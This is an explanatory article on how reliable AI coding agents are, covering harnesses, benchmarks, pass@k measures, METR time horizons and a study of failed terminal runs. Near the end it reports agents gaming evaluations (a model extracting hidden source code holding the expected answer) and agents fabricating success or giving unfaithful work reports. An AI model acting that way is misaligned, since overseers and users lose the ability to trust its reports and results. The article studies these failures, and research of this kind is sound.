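# AI coding agents: how reliable they are and which designs are likely to last

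## What a coding agent is and how its reliability is measured

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next action. Earlier AI coding tools completed the line a programmer was typing or answered questions in a chat window, and the programmer had to paste the answer into the program and test it. An agent makes the edits and tests them itself. It works inside a repository, the collection of source files, tests and past versions that a team keeps for one program, and returns changed files, often as a pull request (a proposed change that goes through review before it joins the main codebase).

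A coding agent can take hundreds of actions in a single run with nobody watching. The practical questions are how often such a run produces working software and whether the same agent would succeed again on the same task.

### One bug fix through the loop

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses a bug report from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a clear task. A user reported that the function kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" with an error about a variable "referenced before assignment", which means the function reads a variable that no earlier line has set. An agent would typically work on this task as follows.

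The software around the model sends it a prompt containing the bug report, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to search the repository for "kernS". The software runs the search, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then opens the file at the right line, writes a three-line script to reproduce the crash, and runs it. The script produces the same error, so the agent has found the right place. It edits the function so that the variable always has a value, then runs the script again, followed by the project's existing tests. If a test fails because the edit changed the result for some other input, the software adds the failure message to the prompt and the model makes a narrower edit. Once the tests pass, the model writes a closing message instead of requesting another tool, which ends the run.

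A step is one model call and the action it leads to, and a trajectory is the full record of a run. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first agents of this kind, whose successful runs followed much the same order. In all of them, the agent began by reproducing or locating the bug, and from about the fifth step it mostly edited and ran code. With GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21.

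The model's only memory from one step to the next is the prompt, which keeps growing. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse computation it has already done. An early wrong guess also stays in the prompt, and every later step builds on it.

### The harness

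The software around the model is called the harness, or in many papers the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model coupled with a harness. Under this definition, a score measures the model and harness together, so the model's name alone does not identify what was tested.

The instructions are the simplest part. Codex builds them from text that OpenAI wrote for the specific model, the user's own rules, and a note on which folder the agent is working in.

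Tools are the actions the model can request. Codex offers a command line, a planning list and web search, and users can connect more. In 2024 the choice of tools made a large difference because models then handled an ordinary command line badly. So Yang and colleagues built simpler commands: a search that returns at most 50 matches, a viewer that displays 100 lines of a file at a time, and an editor that rejects any change that breaks the file's syntax. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with these commands, 15.0% without the editor's syntax check, and 11.0% with an ordinary command line.

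Context management keeps the growing prompt within the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take into account at once. A long run will otherwise exceed that limit. SWE-agent shortened every tool output older than the last five to a single line. Codex uses compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Both methods remove details, and the harness can't reliably predict which ones the agent will need later.

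Permissions limit what the agent can do. Codex gives the model instructions on which folders it can write to, whether it has network access and when it must ask the user before running a command. Bolin notes that the sandbox, which enforces these limits, covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects must enforce their own limits.

Codex stops and returns control to the user when the model produces a message without a tool request, so the model itself usually determines when the work is done. Harnesses usually add an outer limit. SWE-agent, for example, had a budget of $4 per task and submitted whatever edits existed once that was spent.

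### Pipelines, agents and a short history

A language model can also fix bugs without choosing its own next step, by working through a fixed pipeline whose stages a programmer has set in advance. The standard example is Agentless, a system from July 2024. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes it as replacing open-ended interaction with a set order of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. Such a pipeline would do well on the SymPy bug, since the report nearly pinpoints the faulty line. It does worse when the first stage picks the wrong file and no later stage can correct the choice. An agent can go back and look elsewhere, but it can also pursue irrelevant leads. Some designs fall in between. RepairAgent, for example, lets the model choose its actions but limits the tools available at each stage of a fixed scheme.

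SWE-agent appeared in May 2024 and solved 12.5% of a large set of real bugs. The best earlier system, which retrieved some files and asked the model for a fix in a single step, had solved 3.8%. In an early comparison that August, OpenAI tested GPT-4o in several openly available harnesses, and Agentless, a pipeline, scored highest, with 33.2% on an easier selection of the same bugs. OpenHands, an extensible open platform for agents, dates from the same period. In 2025 the model developers released their own command-line agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which launched that April. Meanwhile, some harnesses became simpler. Mini-SWE-agent, a successor to SWE-agent, drops the special commands and gives the model only a command line, the set-up that had scored worst in 2024.

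### What the benchmarks contain

Studies of coding agents often use two benchmarks. The first, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent receives the text of a real bug report and the repository as it stood before the bug was fixed. The agent never sees the tests that decide its score. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass with the human developer's fix, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. For the SymPy bug, the test checks that kernS returns the right expression for the reported input. Other tests passed before the fix and must still pass, to catch repairs that break something else. The agent gets credit for a task only if every test in both groups passes.

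The word "Verified" refers to a screening by 93 software developers, who reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of them. In one discarded task, a scikit-learn user complained that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with exact wording, which the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. Most of the 500 tasks in the final set are small. The developers judged that 196 of the fixes would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take over an hour. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed", for reasons covered in the discussion of whether maintainers would accept the code.

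Terminal-Bench, which appeared in May 2025, covers a wider range of command-line work, from configuring networks to analysing data. Each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated computer environment with everything the task needs), a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows the task is possible. In one example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the agent must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The finished model must take up less than 150 megabytes and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the agent has not seen. The tests check only the result, so the agent can use any method, but it must again pass every test to get credit.

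Terminal-Bench's tasks change so often that a score means little without its version number. In May 2026 the maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, including one whose instructions specified one database query language while its tests required another. Two months later they replaced the set with 74 harder tasks. Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, solved 83.8% of version 2.1 but 33.8% of version 3.0, according to the Terminal-Bench announcement. Version 4.0 followed in August with 66 tasks and a limit of eight hours for each. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the September results in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* with 64.8%. The current leaderboards in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* show a best score of 71.2% on version 4.1 as of late November.

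### Passing once and passing every time

The pass rate is the share of tasks whose final state satisfies the tests. It doesn't show how consistent an agent is, and the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Researchers therefore use three measures: pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of k runs does, and pass^k the chance that all k do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. In three tries, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 34.3% chance of succeeding every time. The higher figure is the relevant one if something, such as a good test suite, can identify a successful attempt. If the agent runs unattended, the lower figure is closer to what its owner will experience.

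Real agents are less erratic than this example implies. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, they estimate its pass@k on that task as 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k) and its pass^k as C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. They then average each measure over all tasks. A task solved in 6 of 10 runs has a pass@5 of 100%, since any five of those runs include a success, but a pass^5 of only 6/252, or 2.4%.

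Devstral-2, an open model from the French company Mistral, solved 63.5% of tasks in a single run, 76.2% at least once in five runs, and 49.1% in all five. If it had the same 63.5% chance of solving every task, the last two figures would have been 99% and 10%. Instead, it solves about half the tasks almost every time and about a quarter almost never, so most of the randomness is in the remaining quarter or so. For DeepSWE-preview, a smaller model, the three figures were 34.4%, 52.9% and 15.5%, which means that it reliably solves less than half as many tasks as it solves in a typical run.

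Both are weak models by the standards of late 2026, but the gap remains. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tests coding agents on work beyond bug fixing, and scores fall by a factor of two to three when agents must succeed in all three tries rather than at least one. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap outside coding in *APIFlow-Bench*, where agents send chains of requests to simulated web services. Across 19 models, the share of tasks solved at least once in five tries ranged from 85% to 92%, while the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. Given enough attempts, a cheap model looks almost as capable as an expensive one, and much of the expensive model's advantage is consistency.

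Randomness also makes agents harder to compare. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated a whole benchmark run under identical conditions, the best and worst of ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the model was set to always choose its most likely next word. In one task, making a class in the Django web framework usable in a Python loop, two runs of the same model produced identical text for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then phrased the next sentence slightly differently. One run went on to search a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. The researchers estimate that detecting a real difference of two points takes about nine runs per agent, but many published comparisons use only one.

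### How small error rates add up

The usual explanation for why long tasks are so much harder than short ones is that every step adds another chance to fail. If a task takes N steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and any error ruins the run, then the chance of success is p^N. With steps that are 99% reliable, a 100-step run succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and the chance of success falls below 50% at step 69. To finish 100 steps with a probability of 90%, an agent needs to be about 99.9% reliable per step (0.9^(1/100)).

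| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold increase in task length requires a tenfold cut in the error rate to keep the same success rate. Either a better model or automatic checks can reduce errors. If a test or a compiler exposes nine errors in ten and the agent repairs them, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Halving the model's own error rate to 0.5% would raise success only to 61%. This is the basic argument for adding automatic checks to an agent, and it holds up reasonably well even though the mathematical model behind it is crude.

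The formula is crude because errors are not independent and not all of them are fatal. An average error rate of 1% per step could arise because nine runs in ten are flawless and the tenth, in which the agent has misunderstood the project, goes wrong at every tenth step. About 90% of 100-step runs would then succeed, whereas the formula predicts 37% from the same average. Wan and colleagues tested the formula by comparing single subtasks with chains of 20. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the single subtasks, which predicts a 35% success rate on the chains, but it solved 72.7% of them. Part of the difference arises because the grading skips some of the intermediate results. They think the rest comes from correlation, since a model that copes with the early parts of a chain tends to cope with the later ones.

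Dependence can also work against the agent. In Yang and colleagues' runs, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after a failed edit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports results both above and below the simple curve.

Agents recover from many mistakes, but runs often fail because of a single mistake that nobody corrects. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes the difficulty of long tasks to early mistakes that go uncaught, not to agents making mistakes more often. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them on question-answering tasks. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake was in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those cases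 no agent acted on it. The checking term in the calculation therefore deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, since it assumes that an agent acts on the errors a check exposes.

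## How long a task agents can finish: METR's time horizons

A pass rate depends on how hard a benchmark's tasks are, so scores on different benchmarks are difficult to compare. In March 2025 METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced a measure that expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to finish it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they solve, so the horizon does not show how long an agent works.

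### Timing people and running agents

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task is two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Human reviewers check attempts that may involve cheating, where the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended, and rescore them if necessary.

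METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(ln t − ln h50)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h50 is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h50, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by 2^β, so the larger β is, the more sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h50 and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The logarithm is useful because the tasks range from about one second to more than 20 hours.

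### The trend up to November 2026

The first version of the measure used 170 tasks and showed the best models' horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In early 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed the same, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimated speed of recent progress therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the set.

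By May even the larger task set was too easy to measure the best models, and METR warns on its page that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR therefore added harder tasks in its update of 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

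The 27-hour horizon is well below what the older results would predict. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and doubling every 3.6 months from there would give roughly 70 hours by November. Either the 12-hour estimate was too high or the new tasks are harder for their length, and evidence below supports the first explanation.

Under METR's original trend, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) in 2030. At the current pace, a 27-hour horizon would reach 167 hours in less than ten months. It isn't clear what a horizon that long would mean. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that one person has to hold a whole debugging problem in mind, whereas a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably finishes 80-hour tasks might make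 progress on a project of almost any size. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

### What a 50% horizon hides

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can solve some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Bjarnason and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their repeated runs. Users can safely delegate tasks in the first group if they know which ones they are, but they can't tell from length alone.

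The 80% horizon is usually far shorter. In March 2026 METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. (The 14.5 hours that METR reported in February predates a correction to its curve fitting.) These two numbers are enough to recover the slope. Setting P to 0.8 in the formula gives

β = ln 4 / ln(h50/h80) = 1.386 / ln(719/70) ≈ 0.6

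With this slope, shortening a task from 12 hours to 6 raises the chance of success only from 50% to about 60%. If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, as in the simple compounding model, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly four hours, but it is actually a tenth. Opus 4.6 can do many long tasks and still fails some short ones, which suggests that success depends heavily on the kind of task as well as its length.

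The formula gives a horizon for any success rate p:

t = h50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6 this comes to 18 minutes at 90%, 5 minutes at 95% and about 20 seconds at 99%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which gives a β of about 0.8 and a 95% horizon of about 4 minutes. Taken literally, these figures mean that the 50% horizon grew fivefold from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, while the 95% horizon grew only from about 4 minutes to 5.

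That conclusion would be unsafe, because the curve's shape at high success rates depends on a few odd failures. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails one of them anyway, the fitted curve has to become shallower everywhere, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by pretending that Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its results had improved, and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. METR also tried giving all models the same slope, which predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the standard method. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to each version.

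| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 95% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Same slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 15 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes treated as solved | 9 hours | just over 2 hours | about 22 minutes |

The 95% figure varies by a factor of four even though the agent's work is almost identical in each case. According to METR (2026), measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Time horizons can't yet show which models are good enough for work that is worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98%.

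A fixed success rate may also be unfair to the models, since people fail more often on long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. By this standard, horizons double every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8. But the testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so METR leaves failed human attempts out of its time estimates. Counting those failures makes people look less capable than they are and probably exaggerates the models' progress.

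### How much the human times matter

The horizons can be no more accurate than the human task times they are based on, and some of those times are poor estimates. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (HCAST is one of the task collections METR uses) reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR has no valid human timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. Valid timings are scarcest for long tasks, which matter most for current models. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

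METR estimates that four in five individual human timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and four in five expert estimates are within a factor of four. Errors this large tend to inflate the best models' horizons, because the tasks listed as longest will include many whose length METR overestimated, and a model that solves them gets credit for the overestimate. METR's rough correction would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%.

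One correction raises the horizons instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in November. If someone works on a task for five hours and gives up, the task probably takes longer than five hours, but METR's averages ignore that attempt. Including failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A published horizon of 12 hours is therefore compatible with a true one of 7 or 17 hours, even before allowing for the small number of tasks.

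The doubling time is much more reliable, and in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis it changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can distort the trend, and ErnestScribbler identifies one that the available data can't rule out. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, in which case the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the true horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. METR's researchers also worry that a consistent error in the guessed lengths of long tasks could have distorted METR's estimate of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

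Even with perfect timings, a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about an hour for the best models of early 2025, and some of that rapid growth probably came from crossing this range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential, and current models are well past the range.

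### Too few long tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than anything in the statistics. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The upper end is based on 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. These results are strong evidence that it could do some work of that length, but they are far from enough to tell a 10-hour horizon from a 30-hour one.

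METR has so few long tasks that a handful can change a model's time horizon by hours, and strength in one kind of work can look like a general improvement. About 15% of the 228 tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks in the RE-Bench collection, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the model is simply good at optimisation problems.

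Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive. Commenting on abstractapplic's (2025) post, METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. The November update adds long tasks, but each new set also changes what METR is measuring, as happened when the set grew from 170 tasks to 228.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs with cheating.

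### Clean tasks and work that needs judgement

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a program can check, while most professional work involves other people, unstated requirements and knowledge of an existing codebase. METR accepts that this is a limitation and says that agents do worse on messier tasks. It compares the humans in its measure to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. Agents also perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

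This gap may persist because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's benchmark tasks, like the training tasks, are easy to check, so results on them may overstate how well models do on other tasks.

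METR mainly replies that it found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. For example, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A critic of the chart, writing in the AI news outlet Transformer, answers that many of these other benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that developers train heavily for all of them. If so, the similar trends are weaker evidence than they seem. They still support a general upward trend, but not a single doubling time for all kinds of work.

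The November update tests judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so the weakness is not a fixed limit. But coding agents also have to make judgements of this kind, such as whether a design will be easy to extend, and a mistake may not become apparent for months, if ever.

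### Inside OpenAI and Google

Two AI companies have released figures on how well agents do the work of the companies' own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) appeared two days before METR's update. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

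Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such records contradict the forecasts people draw from METR's chart. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, based on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon in Google's case. Naam compares these with a figure of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times the OpenAI horizon and 177 times the Google one.

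The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and was not measured by METR. It also describes the best model from any company. When Naam compares each company's own models with their own index scores, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. A rough comparison with METR's measurements gives an even smaller gap. If an agent completes 46% of tasks that take about three hours, its 50% horizon is a little over two hours, or about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. For the 80% horizon, dividing 27 hours by ten, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6, gives 2.7 hours, about 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. These estimates mix different models and use a ratio from an older one, so they only indicate that the gap is closer to tenfold than hundredfold.

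The two sides measure length differently, so even a tenfold gap doesn't mean agents are ten times worse at real work. METR times people who are new to the project. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code might finish in 20 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours, and the same work would then count as a much shorter task. Success is also harder to define in research than in a benchmark with an automatic scorer.

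Naam's objections include impossible tasks, which METR tries to remove from its set but which are common in real research. They shorten the horizon most at high success rates. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this alone would cut the agent's 80% horizon to a tenth of its length, but its 50% horizon only to about half. Since the gap at OpenAI seems to be large at both levels, impossible tasks probably explain only part of it.

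Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. This may be the more serious objection, because differences in definition could explain a constant gap but not a growing one. However, the tasks researchers give their agents change from month to month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) notes that agents were taking on increasingly complex work. If people hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability, even among tasks of the same length. Four months of such data can't separate the effect of harder tasks from a real slowdown in the agents' improvement.

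In the same September post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because a person directs the intern and the claim includes no success rate.

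## How agent runs go wrong: a study of 1,794 terminal sessions

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when failing agent runs go wrong and whether anything could have saved them, which pass rates and time horizons don't show. Of the study's 1,794 runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. The runs cover seven models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Devstral 2), each in three harnesses: the minimal MiniSWE, the larger OpenHands, and Terminus 2, Terminal-Bench's own reference harness.

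Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run. Two people then independently read the full record of every failed run, checked the draft against it and made the final decisions. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement). Working from the same draft may have raised their agreement. The sample leaves out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, so it can't show how often agents run out of time.

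### Three moments in a failed run

The annotators marked three steps in each failed run. The decisive error is the mistake that determined the failure, which isn't always the first mistake. The point of no recovery is the step after which the agent never gets back on course. The first visible sign is the first output that reveals the problem, such as an error message or a failing test. These came at median steps of about 7, 12 and 16 respectively, in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

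Agents usually had little time to correct the decisive error. Measured within each run, the median gap between that error and the point where the run became unrecoverable was one step, although the medians for the two events are five steps apart. In 39% of runs both came at the same step, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

In one run, GPT-5 in Terminus 2 had to build a website inside an existing repository managed with Git, the standard version-control tool. At step 2 it ran a command meant to find the repository and change into its folder. The command failed without printing anything. A successful change of folder also prints nothing, so the agent assumed it was inside the repository. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and it wrote every page of the site there. The next 16 steps produced no error. At step 23 the agent tried to add its files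 to the repository, and Git returned the message "not a git repository". A quick command to print the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

The annotators placed the point of no recovery at step 6 because the agent never reconsidered its assumption, but it might still have moved the finished pages into the repository at step 23. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they call an error unrecoverable only because they saw no recovery from it. Every failed run has such a point by this definition, so the medians can't show that runs become unrecoverable early. Testing that requires restarting agents from different steps, as the experiment with newer models described below did.

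### What causes the decisive error

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| **Misused information** | **57.9%** |
| Acted on an unverified assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misread a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before basic checks | 3.7% |
| **Lack of knowledge or skill** | **32.8%** |
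| Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Chose a reasonable approach but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
| **Environment and other causes** | **9.4%** |

In the largest group, the agent already had the information it needed or could easily have obtained it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. It used sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and received the message "sudo: not found". This means that the program is missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually built the folder somewhere else. Its second attempt had already created /srv/shared, which was evidence that it did have permission. The agent could have inferred this from the error, which came from a command set to run only if the folder had been created successfully.

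Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents go wrong more often because they misuse information than because they lack the ability to do the task. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because a harness can more easily remind an agent of the requirements or make it confirm which folder it is in than supply missing expertise. It is less convincing as a claim about models, since knowing when to check an assumption is also an ability, and better models may have more of it. Misused information was the largest category for every combination of model and harness, but its share ranged from 44% to 80%. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for the models of late 2026, because they varied so much among models of similar age.

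*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* supports the general picture with a different set of labels on 2,518 runs. Reasoning and planning errors make up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid commands, make up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A string of rejected commands late in a run therefore usually results from an earlier mistake. The paper is not independent confirmation, because its coding runs come from five of the same 2025 models and both studies draw on CodeTracer, a public collection of agent runs.

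The mix of causes may also change on longer tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, systematically lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks grew longer, planning errors and forgotten constraints came to dominate, while false assumptions occurred in both short and long tasks. Most of the Terminal-Bench runs were too short to reveal much about projects that take hundreds of steps.

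### Recovering from mistakes

In the Terminal-Bench study, agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, typically within five steps. Failed and successful runs produced visible error signals about equally often (72% and 74%), but agents reacted to at least one signal before the point of no recovery in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

The 37% figure makes failing agents look more careless than they were. Some ignored warnings, but in many failed runs the first visible sign of trouble came after the agent could no longer recover.

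Feedback from the environment seems to matter more than whether an agent notices its own mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, agents that made a mistake still solved 72% of tasks that involved fixing bugs in a repository, but only 19% of terminal tasks. Yet the bug-fixing agents were worse at noticing their mistakes, overlooking 76% of them in their reasoning. The repository's tests exposed many of these mistakes and confirmed the repairs, while terminal tasks often had no such check. Within each kind of task, agents that noticed a mistake were hardly more likely to recover than agents that didn't. The comparison is observational and the two kinds of task differ in other ways, but it fits the earlier calculation in which automatic checks greatly reduce the effective error rate.

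Only 18% of the failed Terminal-Bench runs ended soon after they became unrecoverable. In 24%, the agent kept repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after that point. In another 15%, the agent mostly repeated the same failed approach, and in 28% it ran checks that could no longer change the result.

### Fabricated success

In the remaining 15%, the agent mainly fabricated success, claiming to have finished the task and backing the claim with false evidence. Counting runs in which this occurred alongside other behaviour, the share rises to 26%. Fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery in 84% of cases, so it was usually a response to failure and not the cause of it. (Deliberately gaming a task's tests is a related problem, which the discussion of cheating covers.)

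Newer models also report success that their records contradict. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on building and improving other agents, and compares their final reports with what they did. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output for both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. In an example from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent reported that it had fixed a database's initialisation, but its code discarded every instruction meant to set the database up.

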